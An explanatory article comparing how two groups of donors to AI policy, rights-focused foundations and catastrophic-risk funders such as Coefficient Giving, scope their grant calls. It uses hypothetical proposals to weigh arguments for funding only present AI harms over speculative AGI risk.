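# Why funders of public-interest AI policy leave out speculative AGI risk

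## Two groups of donors for AI policy work

Public-interest AI policy is research, advocacy, litigation and organising that aims to make the rules on artificial intelligence (AI) serve the public rather than the companies that build it. Consumer groups, civil-rights organisations, think tanks and university centres do much of this work, and many of them depend on grants. Their donors fall roughly into two groups. One has its roots in civil rights, labour, democracy and digital rights, and pays mostly for responses to harm that AI systems already cause. The other started from the fear of a global catastrophe and pays for work on what far more capable systems might do. The first group mostly leaves such work out of its grant programmes, and donors, grantees and critics disagree about whether it should.

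### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Some definitions are much stricter than others, so whether AGI seems near or far off depends on the definition used. Speculative AGI risk is the harm that people expect from systems more capable than today's, such as the loss of human control over them. Those who would leave the subject out call the risk "speculative", and the people who fund work on it contest the label.

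Present harms come from AI systems already in use and include discrimination, surveillance, unsafe products and lost work. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a global disaster, up to human extinction. It overlaps with AGI risk, but a catastrophe need not involve AGI. For example, a terrorist who used an ordinary chatbot to help design a germ could in principle kill millions.

Two grants show the difference. The Spanish foundation Civio used money from the European AI & Society Fund, a Brussels body that supports civil-society groups, to take a lawsuit about a system called BOSCO to Spain's Supreme Court. Civio won, and its director, David Cabo, credits the fund's support in the European AI & Society Fund's *About Us*. The ruling set a precedent for algorithmic transparency, the public's ability to find out how an automated system reaches its decisions. In July 2015, the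 Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, gave £1 million to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The money was for policy and technical research on the development of machine intelligence, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). The Oxford centre's subject was the long-term prospect of machines more intelligent than people.

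A private foundation is a charity that gets its money from one person, family or company and mainly gives grants to others. In a pooled fund, several foundations put money into one body, which grants it under shared rules about what the money can pay for. The European AI & Society Fund's *Shaping AI to better serve society* says its members pool their money to have an impact that "no individual funder can achieve alone".

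### Foundations with roots in rights and democracy

The first group came to AI through its work on the internet. In February 2015 the Ford, MacArthur, Knight, Open Society and Mozilla foundations started the NetGain Partnership to work on privacy, free speech and equal access online. Together, the five already spent about $50 million a year on internet and technology issues, according to the Ford Foundation's *Leading foundations join together to launch initiative*. Eight experts spoke at the launch on subjects such as the surveillance of social movements and encryption after the Snowden leaks, and none of their talks had AI in its title.

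According to the NetGain Partnership's own history, each member hoped to learn how digital technology would help or hurt the causes it already served. Algorithms were one example among several in that account, alongside online journalism. A foundation that works on racial justice or labour rights therefore came to AI as a new influence on a problem it was already working on. The same members later put $18 million into what they called public interest technology. The MacArthur Foundation's *$18M Grants Advance Public Interest Technology* lists civil liberties, civil rights and consumer protection among the issues the grants would cover.

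Grants specifically for AI followed. From 2017 to 2022, the Knight and Hewlett foundations, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Luminate, a funder in the Omidyar group, gave $26 million to a joint MIT and Harvard project on the ethics and governance of AI. In 2021 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru set up an institute to study AI's effects on marginalised groups, with $3.7 million from MacArthur, Ford, Open Society, Rockefeller and the Kapor Center. Both figures come from The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023). Gebru and her colleague Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League also received money from these foundations, had done research on racial and gender bias in facial recognition. Their findings persuaded Amazon, IBM and other companies to pull back from the technology in 2020. This was a good example for foundations looking for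 proof that outside research could change what companies do.

A group of funders met at Mozilla's Berlin office in 2019 to discuss how to influence the direction of AI in Europe, and seven of them launched the European AI Fund in September 2020, according to Mozilla's *Launching the European AI Fund*. The European Commission was preparing years of new digital policy at the time. In idw's *New European AI Fund to shape the direction of AI in Europe* (2020), the co-chairs of the fund's board explained the launch by saying that in debates over AI rules "the voice of civil society often gets lost".

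The fund opened with a call for €1 million and, citing the urgency of the work, raised the total to €1.55 million for sixteen organisations. Some were digital-rights groups. Others, such as the European Patients' Forum, the European Network Against Racism and Friends of the Earth Europe, worked mainly on other causes. The King Baudouin Foundation's *Strengthening the voice of civil society in debate on AI* states that bringing in such newcomers was one of the call's two aims. The fund later added "Society" to its name because outsiders did not always see that its mission centred on people's needs.

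### Donors who started from catastrophe

The largest funder in the second group is Coefficient Giving. In 2011 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna were setting up a foundation, Good Ventures, and sought advice from GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the most effective charities. Good Ventures and GiveWell set up a joint project, GiveWell Labs, to investigate any cause anywhere that seemed unusually promising. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the project began to look at global catastrophic risks in 2013, became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and separated from GiveWell in 2017. It took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. For most of its life it worked as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), and it now advises other donors too. It is not a private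 foundation in the sense above.

Unlike NetGain, it compares causes before committing money. Its staff score each cause on importance (how many individuals it affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much more money would help). A donor who works this way has no existing mission for AI to help or hurt, and its causes can be unrelated to one another. Coefficient Giving (2025) lists malaria vaccines, housing reform, farm animals and lead poisoning among its causes, and dates its support for AI safety from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. AI accounts for only part of the more than $4 billion it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give by 2025. It argues for funding AI safety on the grounds that companies benefit from progress immediately, while the risks are "usually uncertain, distant, and imposed on others". It therefore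 counts uncertainty and distance, which others see as reasons not to fund the subject, among its reasons for doing so.

The first large private gift to the field also came in 2015. In January, a few weeks before the NetGain launch, Elon Musk announced a $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, then about a year old, for a global research programme to keep AI beneficial to humanity (Galef 2015). Most of the money was for technical research, and the rest was for economics, law, ethics and policy together (CSER 2015), so policy was a minor part of the programme at first. Not all of the work concerned distant machines. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* lists, among the 37 funded projects, a $136,000 study of AI weapons and how to keep them under meaningful human control. Open Philanthropy also contributed money.

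The institute's biggest donor by far is now Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network and made a large unconditional gift in 2021. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, it refuses money from any company that seeks to build AGI, including Musk's SpaceXAI. It does advocacy work and also funds other organisations. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, of which $26.7 million was grants to charitable organisations.

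The third body is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started in 2019 with about $2 million that traced back to Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who also sits on the Future of Life Institute's board. Its stated concern is the "long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life". It describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications, independent assessors recommend grants, and donors decide. Moskovitz appears beside Tallinn as a source of many of the 2026 grants. A few technology fortunes, with overlapping boards and shared grantees, therefore fund much of this second group.

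Some public-interest funders also have roots in the technology industry, so the two groups do not divide into old endowments and new technology money. eBay's founder gives through Omidyar Network, and Mozilla makes a web browser. In July 2023, The Chronicle of Philanthropy grouped Musk and Open Philanthropy with Ford and MacArthur as "The A.I. Skeptics", in contrast to donors such as Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, who fund faster use of AI in science. Each group also makes some grants typical of the other. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list, for example, includes $142,000 for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-society organisation.

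### The statement, the speech and the pledge of 2023

The two ways of talking about AI appeared together in public in 2023. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*), including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the field's most prominent scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement doesn't mention present harms, but the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calls it "crucial" to address the negative impacts that people around the world already feel.

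Five months later, on 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the United States Embassy in London, the day before she was due at the British government's summit on AI safety. She began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and bio-weapons, and agreed that such threats could endanger humanity's existence and demand global action. She then applied the word "existential" to individual people (Harris 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). When a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deep-fake photographs, and about a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition.

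In the context of her speech, Harris was asking people to consider other harms as well as extinction, though her question alone sounds like a rebuke to those who worry about it. She defined AI safety as covering "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities. But both her examples of threats to humanity involved people misusing AI, and she did not mention machines beyond human control.

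In the same speech she announced that ten philanthropies had made an initial commitment of $200 million. The ten were the Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Mozilla, Kapor and Heising-Simons foundations, Omidyar Network, Open Society Foundations, Democracy Fund and Wallace Global Fund. Their joint release, Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023), gives the sum as more than $200 million and takes over five areas from Harris:

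- democracy and rights
- innovation in the public interest
- workers
- the transparency and accountability of AI models and companies
- international rules

It is hard to tell how much of this money was new, since the foundations illustrated the pledge with "ongoing work" that built on years of investment. The five areas do not include extinction or AGI. But Omidyar Network senior vice president Michele Lawrence Jawando wrote in the accompanying statement about steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms", and the release lists national and international security among the things AI threatens. This wording allowed members to fund work on severe risks.

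### Humanity AI

The first group made its largest commitment on 14 October 2025, when ten foundations launched Humanity AI with $500 million over five years. Six of them had signed the 2023 pledge: Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Packard and Kapor. The other four were the Mellon and Doris Duke foundations, known for supporting the arts and humanities; the Lumina Foundation, which works on education; and the Siegel Family Endowment.

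John Palfrey, the MacArthur Foundation's president, said in its announcement that the coalition was formed because the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them". His complaint is about who decides, and a person who fears loss of control over AGI could make it in the same words. Each member makes grants from its own budget in at least one of five areas. The coalition also has a pooled fund, managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, which was to make its first grants in 2026. MacArthur did not say how the money would be divided between the members' own grants and the pooled fund.

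The five areas are democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) called the last one "defending personal security". Judging by its name, security is the area where work on catastrophic risk would fit most easily, but the examples in MacArthur's announcement are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit and lending.

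## How grant rules leave AGI risk out

When a foundation wants applications, it publishes a call for proposals. The scope rule is the part of the call that sets out which subjects, applicants and methods are eligible. A project on AGI can fail under a scope rule in which the funder never mentions AGI, or fail because there is no call to answer. There are five main ways for it to drop out:

- The funder names AGI or extinction as a subject it will not pay for.
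- The funder lists its issue areas, and AGI does not fit any of them.
- The funder restricts who may lead a project.
- The funder wants certain methods and rejects others.
- The funder publishes no call and approaches the applicants it wants.

Only a rule that excludes AGI by name shows that the funder made a decision about AGI in particular. The other four can exclude AGI as a side effect, along with many unrelated subjects.

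### Exclusions by name

No foundation in the rights-and-democracy group seems to have published a call that names AGI or existential risk as an excluded subject. The closest example comes from Coefficient Giving, in the other group. Mousa (2026), a programme officer there, invited proposals in *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* on how global health work should prepare for very powerful AI. She wrote that the call would not fund work mainly on "the catastrophic-risk end of the AI transition", such as extinction-level threats, because another of the organisation's funds, Navigating Transformative AI, covers it.

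Mousa excludes a kind of risk, but very powerful AI itself stays in scope. She asks applicants to think about futures in which AI fits decades of medical progress into a few years, or automates so much remote work that poor countries lose their service exports. She might fund a quarterly tracker of AI's effects on outsourcing jobs in those countries. An applicant could therefore assume that AGI is coming and still qualify, as long as the project dealt with health or income.

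The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on the safety of many AI agents acting together, also excludes subjects close to its own. Its *Out-of-Scope Topics* lists the safety of single agents first. This includes alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend, which many people who worry about AGI consider the central problem. The foundation excludes some topics because people already pursue them "through other channels". So even a plain exclusion may mean only that the funder expects someone else to fund the work.

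### Humanity AI's call of September 2026

On 10 September 2026 Humanity AI opened a $10 million call, 2% of its five-year commitment, with a deadline of 21 October (Humanity AI, 2026). Grants run from $75,000 to $1 million and last up to three years, so the money would pay for ten projects at the largest size or about 130 at the smallest.

Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* covers three issue areas. Applicants in education should shape AI around the interests of students, teachers and communities. Those in labour and the economy should ensure that AI enhances workers instead of replacing them, and those in humanities, arts and culture should support human creativity and protect artists' work. The call omits democracy and security, the other two of the coalition's five areas.

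AGI work would fit more easily in the two areas missing from the open call. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes the democracy area as "new partnerships and frameworks for AI" that protect democracy, rights and freedoms. A law on the conduct of AI companies could fit that description. The Humanity AI coalition also still names "security for people and our communities" among its priorities. An applicant with a subject outside the call might also get money directly from one of the ten foundations.

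The wording of the three areas leaves some room for AGI. AGI would be an extreme case of AI replacing workers, so a union that wanted to prepare for it could apply under labour. Under education, Humanity AI also wants to "safeguard against risks to humans", without specifying which. But a project on the loss of human control over AI does not clearly fit any of the three.

Many present harms, including the three from Harris's London speech, have no obvious place in Humanity AI's issue areas either. A group that campaigns against police use of facial recognition would have to look for money elsewhere, as would a group that campaigns about extinction. So the issue areas are poor evidence of what Humanity AI thinks about AGI.

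The leadership rule is harder to get round because it applies in all three areas. Humanity AI requires every project to be community-led, which it defines as having "those most affected by the technological changes" set the goals, shape the approach and drive the work. It particularly wants projects led by students, teachers, workers, artists and the organisations that represent them, and it seeks applicants who have not seen themselves as having a role in AI.

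A rule that the most affected people must lead the work is easy to apply to a present harm. If software times warehouse workers' breaks, those workers are the most affected, and they can say what they want to change. A catastrophe from AGI would affect everyone, including people not yet born, so no community has a better claim than another to lead the work. Researchers, lawyers and former officials write most proposals on AGI. To qualify, they would have to let a group such as teachers or musicians set the agenda and accept that the group might choose a different problem.

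The rules also restrict who can apply, regardless of subject. Applicants must be in the United States and work with communities there. The lead organisation must have 501(c)(3) status, the tax status of most American charities, and individuals need a charity with that status to receive the money for them.

Humanity AI accepts projects in which communities help write the rules for AI, build AI on their own terms, or challenge systems that do not serve them. An assembly of educators that drew up AI guidelines for schools would fit the first approach. The funder suggests rules at the local, regional or national level but does not mention international ones.

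Three kinds of project are out of scope: teaching people to use AI tools, promoting particular tools, and work that is mainly research and does not advance "community leadership and action". Excluding the first two has little effect on AGI work. The third matters more, because much AGI policy work consists of forecasts, legal analysis and studies of how a disaster might come about, and most of it would be excluded. The same rule would exclude a sociologist's study of hiring software if it led only to a journal article.

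If a project relies on AI models, Humanity AI also gives priority to open-weight and open-source models over closed ones. A model is open-weight when its developer publishes its numerical parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run it. Donors focused on catastrophic risk often want the weights of the strongest models guarded, and Coefficient Giving lists protecting them from hackers among the subjects it funds. The two positions are compatible, since a school can use a small open model while a company secures its most capable one. Humanity AI's preference does not make any subject ineligible, but it shows how much the two groups can differ on what makes a good project.

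### Themes in Europe and a time limit in Britain

The European AI & Society Fund's July 2026 call is narrower. It offers €2 million for at most 15 projects on data centres, jobs and young people's lives, according to the fund's *Building Narrative Power*. The fund chose these themes because opinion research suggested that the public cares about them most. Applicants must do narrative work, which means developing ways to talk about AI and testing them on particular audiences. A lawsuit like Civio's would not qualify on its own.

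The fund deliberately avoids a technical definition of AI. It wants its grants to cover the effects of AI systems, the buildings and machines they run on, and the economics of the supply chain, and to keep up as the technology changes. Projects about AGI are therefore not automatically ineligible. A Polish trade union that wanted to test messages about AGI and mass unemployment could argue that its project fits the theme of jobs. But it would be at a disadvantage, because the fund wants organisations to talk with communities about how AI affects them "now".

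For this programme, the fund accepts applicants from the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, but not from Britain. This excludes a country with a long record of research on extreme risks from AI, though it also excludes British digital-rights groups.

*Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, written for applicants to the British government's "systemic AI safety" grants in 2024, said that the programme's staff were open to a range of assumptions about AI in the next two to five years. They were "less interested in highly advanced capabilities" that might take much longer. This preference did not rule out AGI research, but only researchers who expected AGI within about five years could argue that it lay within the period.

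The staff also asked for work on the systems around AI and ruled out work on the models themselves. On misinformation, for example, they considered a project eligible if it helped people trust genuine content, but not if it trained a model to make fewer factual errors. This rule excluded most technical research on alignment, whatever its time horizon. Some of the suggested topics would still have suited a researcher who worries about AGI, such as how self-modification and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) affect the way AI agents deal with one another, or how insurers could price rare but enormous catastrophes.

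### Coefficient Giving's exclusion of everything else

The best-known call for proposals on the other side, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, rules out work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". It asks for proposals about impacts on the scale of transformative AI, its term for systems that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, issued under the organisation's earlier name, has the same sentence, with a footnote that includes the permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI among these risks.

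Within that limit the call is broad. It has six subject areas:

- technical tools for governance, such as tests of what a model can do
- government policy
- the policies of the companies that build the most capable models
- international governance
- law
- analysis of how AI might develop and what could go wrong

Coefficient Giving will consider an exceptional proposal outside these areas, but only if it helps to reduce catastrophic risk. It acknowledges that many other projects might improve the results of society's growing use of AI, but says they are not its focus. Its time horizon is also much longer than the British one, since it counts risks as "soon" if they could arrive within, for example, 15 years.

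Coefficient Giving accepts applications from anyone in any country, including people who work in companies or on their own, so its formal rule on leadership is much looser than Humanity AI's. But for research projects, it generally favours people with a record of high-quality work and a base at an established institution, such as a think tank or an academic laboratory. It discourages proposals for new organisations with several broad aims. Its first grants are typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year, and it prefers to leave smaller projects to other funders. Humanity AI seeks out newcomers and offers grants from $75,000.

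Coefficient Giving also tells applicants that being familiar with the thinking behind its AI grants will probably improve their chances, although it expects many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. One of its criteria is whether applicants are "scope sensitive", which roughly means that they weigh problems in proportion to their size. Someone who has spent a career on the rights of a few thousand benefit claimants could pass this test, but many people in public-interest law do not share the way of thinking behind it.

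### Grants without an open call

Coefficient Giving closed its governance call on 25 January 2026. It expects to increase its total giving in the field this year, but its staff now spend more time "proactively identifying and addressing gaps". It will probably open similar calls in future but has not decided when. Even while the call was open, it advised earlier grantees to contact the staff member who had handled their last grant. It still publishes calls on other subjects, such as *Project Tailwind*, which seeks founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives.

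On the public-interest side, Humanity AI also gave money before it had an open call. When the Ford Foundation published *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, details of the open call were still to follow "in the coming months". These first grants were worth nearly twice as much as the call. This order suggests that the funders chose the first recipients themselves, though they may have received proposals in some other way.

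Open calls are scarce in Europe too. The European AI & Society Fund says there are "far too few open applications for funding" in its field. It could fund 15 of the 325 applications it received in its previous call, or less than 5%.

If a foundation invites applicants instead of publishing a call for proposals, outsiders have no scope rule to read. Its published list of grants shows who got money, but not why an AGI project is missing. The staff may have turned one down, received no proposal or never thought of the subject. Each reason would imply something different about the funder's view of AGI. Invitations also favour people the staff already know. A think tank that works on superintelligence may have no contacts at the MacArthur Foundation, just as a tenants' association is unlikely to have any at Coefficient Giving.

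### Three invented proposals

Three hypothetical American applicants, each seeking $400,000 over two years, illustrate how the rules work. A warehouse workers' union plans a campaign against software that tracks its members' movements and sets their work pace. A policy institute wants to draft a state bill requiring developers of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) to publish plans for preventing catastrophic misuse and loss of control. A university team wants to study how governments could check whether other governments are complying with a treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

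| Proposal | Humanity AI, open call of 2026 | Coefficient Giving, governance call (closed in January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Union campaign on workplace surveillance | Eligible, with a charity as the lead organisation | Ineligible: no major relevance to catastrophic risk |
| State bill on safety plans for frontier developers | Ineligible as planned: no matching issue area, and experts lead it | Eligible |
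| Study of treaty verification for superintelligence | Ineligible: wrong subject, leaders, method and level of government | Eligible |

The union's campaign almost exactly matches one of Humanity AI's own examples, a coalition of workers that challenges AI surveillance. The only difficulty is tax status. American unions usually fall under section 501(c)(5) of the tax code, so a charity such as a workers' rights group would have to be the lead applicant. Coefficient Giving would reject the campaign however badly the software treated people, because it requires harm on a global scale. The union would have to propose a different project to qualify.

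The policy institute's bill would partly fit Humanity AI's rules. The coalition wants to support rule-making such as state legislation, and the institute could offer action as well as research. But a plan to prevent loss of control does not fall under education, labour or culture, and the institute's lawyers are not the people "most affected", because they are no more affected than anyone else in the state. If a teachers' organisation took over and rewrote the bill to make developers test their tutoring products on pupils' behalf, the project would probably become eligible, but the institute would then be paying its lawyers to draft a different law.

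Under Coefficient Giving's rules, the bill would fit two subject areas, government policy and company policy. The second includes model tests, incident reports and outside audits that developers "could volunteer or be required to implement". But if the institute changed the bill's subject to racial bias in hiring software, the bill would no longer be eligible, even though the drafting and the meetings with legislators would be much the same. The institute could then take the bill to Humanity AI under labour, as long as workers led the campaign.

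The treaty study has no realistic chance of funding under Humanity AI's call. It is research with no community action, it falls outside the three areas, and it concerns relations between states. The study would fit both the technical and international governance areas at Coefficient Giving. The technical area includes ways for a developer to show what it is doing without revealing its secrets, which treaty inspectors would need. A university team is also the kind of applicant Coefficient Giving prefers for research.

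Coefficient Giving's call is closed, so the team would need another funder. This autumn it could apply to the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which offers about $10 million, the same as Humanity AI's call, and closes two days after it, on 23 October. The money is for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do to make AI safer, for example by acting as neutral parties who verify agreements. The team would have to rewrite its study around the role that a country such as Switzerland or Singapore could play. It could not send the same proposal to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which rejects purely policy-oriented work with no technical element and no plausible path to technical use.

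## The case for funding only present harms

Foundations with roots in rights and democracy rarely argue against funding work on AGI. They describe what they want to fund, which usually doesn't include AGI. Most of the explicit arguments for leaving it out come from scholars and campaigners, some of whom receive grants from those foundations.

Few funders have committed to addressing only present harms. The 2023 pledge by Omidyar Network and nine other foundations left room for severe risks. Omidyar Network's *Bending Generative AI's Trajectory Toward a Responsible Technology Future* (2023) lists bioweapons beside bias in automated decisions among the harms to avoid. MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* includes AI, national security and geopolitics among the subjects the foundation will explore. A policy of funding only work on present harms would be stricter than any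 of these statements, though the foundations give reasons that point towards it.

### Results that a funder can check

A harm that has already happened has a victim, and there is often a record of it and a law against it. A funder who pays for work on that harm can later find out whether the work helped.

*Trustworthy AI Funding Principles* (Alotta, Byrd and colleagues, 2023) describes Countering Tenant Screening, a Mozilla-funded project that Wonyoung So launched in 2022. Landlords buy reports on prospective tenants from screening companies, and may turn people away because of biased data or software. The project collects these reports from renters and looks for patterns in the refusals. American law already forbids landlords to discriminate by race, so a renter with evidence of a racial pattern can file a complaint.

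The other grantee, AI Forensics, built a tool to track which videos TikTok hides or promotes. Its uses were unclear when Mozilla first funded it in 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the group used the tool to show that TikTok had blocked international content for all users in Russia. Marc Faddoul, the group's co-director, says TikTok acknowledged this only after the investigation, when journalists began talking to the company. Mozilla could therefore point to a specific result of its grant.

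By comparison, suppose a foundation pays for the invented policy institute's work on a state bill on safety plans for frontier AI. The legislature passes the bill, developers publish their plans, and ten years go by without a catastrophe. The foundation still can't tell whether the bill prevented one, because those years might have passed without a catastrophe anyway.

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, whereas nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. They were criticising companies that promise to build "safe AGI", but their argument also applies to grants, because a funder who cannot say what the system is will have trouble judging a project to make it safe.

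This argument applies to every attempt to prevent a rare disaster, so a foundation that followed it consistently would also have to stop funding work against nuclear war. Many people would think that a bad result. Funders of present harms have also complained about donors who want proof too soon. The European AI & Society Fund's *Shaping the AI debate* reports that civil-society groups told researchers working with the fund that short-term grants, which usually demand immediate measurable results, pull the groups away from slower work on what society believes about AI. Mozilla goes further and tells other funders to accept that many projects in this field will fail, and to think about what happens in five or ten years.

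Defenders can reply that they don't need quick results, only a way to learn eventually that a grant was a mistake. If TikTok had hidden nothing, AI Forensics would have found nothing, and Mozilla would have known. Funders can also check some results of work on AGI policy, such as whether a bill passed or a company published a plan, though these are only steps towards the goal. The same is true of some work on present harms. A law on hiring software can pass without changing who gets hired, but a researcher can check whether hiring changed. This gives a funder a reason to prefer present harms when two projects look equally valuable, but it is a weak reason to ignore a risk that might be thousands of times larger.

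No foundation seems to have given this argument as its own reason for leaving out AGI risk. MacArthur comes closest, with a strategy of evaluation, auditing and accountability that suits systems already in use.

### A mission and the people affected

Funders have said much more about this point themselves. Alotta and her colleagues tell other foundations that they don't need new values to respond to AI and should apply the ones they have. A foundation that cares about climate justice or racial equality should assume that AI already affects its cause, and look for projects connected to its existing grants. They also write that expertise "lives at the site of the experience", so the people a system harms often know more about solutions than the "usual suspects" who build technology or write policy on it.

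The other foundations make a similar case. In the 2023 joint release, Darren Walker, then the Ford Foundation's president, praised Ford's grantees for showing the "uneven social impacts of AI". The Kapor Foundation, which works on equality in technology, marked the same pledge by thanking partners such as the NAACP, Color of Change and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights. In PR Newswire's *National Funders Commit $25M*, its chief executive, Allison Scott, pointed to disparities in who creates technologies and who benefits from them. Siegel Endowment's *Who Controls AI?*, on Humanity AI's first grants, states as a "fundamental belief" that the communities most affected should have the greatest say. It cites polling in which 55% of American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives.

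According to these statements, a foundation chooses what to fund by starting from its cause and asking the people it serves what they need. It leaves out work on AGI when those people don't ask for it, though none of the statements rejects such work.

In the autumn of 2023, Omidyar Network commissioned focus groups from FGS Global, a communications consultancy, to help decide which projects to put first. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the feedback was that immediate harms such as "racial bias, deepfakes and protecting IP" should come before existential risk. Omidyar Network then announced $30 million for generative AI. The first recipients included the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, which was funded to bring workers' experiences of AI to Congress and state legislatures, and Humane Intelligence, which audits AI systems. The Collective Intelligence Project received money to run public assemblies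 on what people want from AI.

This is the clearest case on record of a funder in this group weighing AGI-type risks against present harms and choosing to focus on present harms. But Axios did not report how many people took part, who they were or how the moderators phrased the question. A focus group is a small guided conversation, so it can show how people reason about a subject but not what share of the public agrees with them.

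Omidyar Network's later research was larger and had more mixed results. Between December 2024 and January 2025 it commissioned four focus groups, with policy staff in Washington and well-informed followers of technology in Atlanta and the Bay Area. It also interviewed nine industry leaders and surveyed 1,600 workers online, half of them from union households. Its report *How do we make the case for digital technology* (2025) concludes that concerns about AI "tend to be about immediate and current anxieties", such as privacy and misinformation. Few discussion participants expected technology to become autonomous soon.

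The survey of workers complicates this. Workers could choose up to three worries from a list of eleven, and "develop beyond the control of humans" came third, after data breaches and damage to children's social skills. Of the three harms that Axios listed from the 2023 groups, unpaid use of people's creative work came eighth, deepfakes ninth, and racial and gender bias tenth. The gaps are small, since between 12% and 25% of each group of workers chose each worry. If a foundation should follow the concerns of the people it serves, this survey gives it about as much reason to fund work on loss of control as on bias.

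Other evidence supports the view that people respond more to nearby harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 respondents, reports that concern about AI rises when a message deals with jobs, relationships or mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. It suggests that these warnings may fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot connect extinction to their own lives.

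Campaigners can use these findings to decide what to talk about, but the findings provide little evidence about which risk is larger. If people underestimate exponential growth, they will also underestimate a danger that grows exponentially, and their lack of concern would be part of the problem. Trippenbach and colleagues want more effective governance of AI and treat the public's response as a barrier to work around. Someone who fears extinction could use their results to campaign on jobs while hoping for rules that also cover loss of control.

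The main difficulty with asking affected people to set priorities is that they have no experience of harms that have never happened. People affected by automated benefit cuts know things that the funder does not, which makes their testimony valuable. A focus group in early January 2020 would probably have ranked a pandemic well below the cost of healthcare, and its members would have been right about their own lives at the time. People not yet born, who would lose most from extinction, can't take part at all.

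Foundations can reply that they have no mandate to govern. They spend private money on public questions, and consulting people is one of the few things that makes this acceptable. The European AI & Society Fund says it works where civil society "has legitimacy and credibility to act". An anti-racism group already has standing to speak about a biased police system but would have to earn it on superintelligence. This is a good reason for a particular foundation to stay with what it knows, but it does not show that AGI risk is small, or that a foundation whose mission covers peace or security should do the same.

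### A division of labour among donors

Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund already fund work on AGI and extreme risks. A foundation that cares about neglectedness could therefore decide that its money would do more good elsewhere.

Public-interest funders say they look for gaps, but none seems to have said that it leaves AGI alone because others cover it. Alotta and colleagues write that philanthropy should direct money "where industry will not or cannot". They want Mozilla to move money from where it is to where it is missing, and put the foundation's spending on trustworthy AI at about $20 million a year. In 2026 the Associated Press, which receives money from Omidyar Network for its AI coverage, reported that Omidyar Network had narrowed its focus to fill what its leaders saw as gaps in philanthropy's work on AI. In both cases the gaps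 seem to be those left by industry or by philanthropy in general, and neither organisation mentions donors who fear AGI.

A survey by the Center for Effective Philanthropy found that only 10% of foundations support their grantees in using AI, and only half of those focus on ethical AI. If these figures are right, about one foundation in twenty pays for the kind of work the Kapor Foundation wants more of.

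The sums do not show that AGI work has enough money, though. Humanity AI's commitment averages $100 million a year, nearly four times what the Future of Life Institute granted to charities in 2025. Including Coefficient Giving's spending would narrow or reverse the difference, but a fair comparison would also have to separate its policy spending from its technical research spending. How much money AGI work should get depends on how large the risk is, so the argument about division of labour cannot by itself establish that the work is well funded.

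A division of labour also works best when somebody has arranged it. Mousa could leave catastrophic risks out of her call because a colleague's fund covers them. The two groups of donors appear to have no such arrangement, so each may assume the other is funding work that neither funds. For example, if a civil-rights lawyer wanted to study how emergency powers over a dangerous AI system might threaten civil liberties, one group could consider the project too speculative and the other could consider it too far from catastrophe. Because much of the money for AGI work comes from a few technology fortunes, an organisation that won't accept such money has very few places to apply.

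The best reply is about skill more than money. Ford and MacArthur have spent decades working with civil-rights groups, unions and public-interest lawyers, and their staff can judge whether a litigation plan is sound. They would be much worse at judging a method for verifying compliance with a treaty on computer chips. A badly chosen grant on AGI could produce work that embarrasses the field, while the same money given to a familiar grantee would almost certainly do something useful. But a foundation can hire people with the skills it lacks, and MacArthur's plan to explore national security suggests that it thinks at least some of those skills are worth acquiring.

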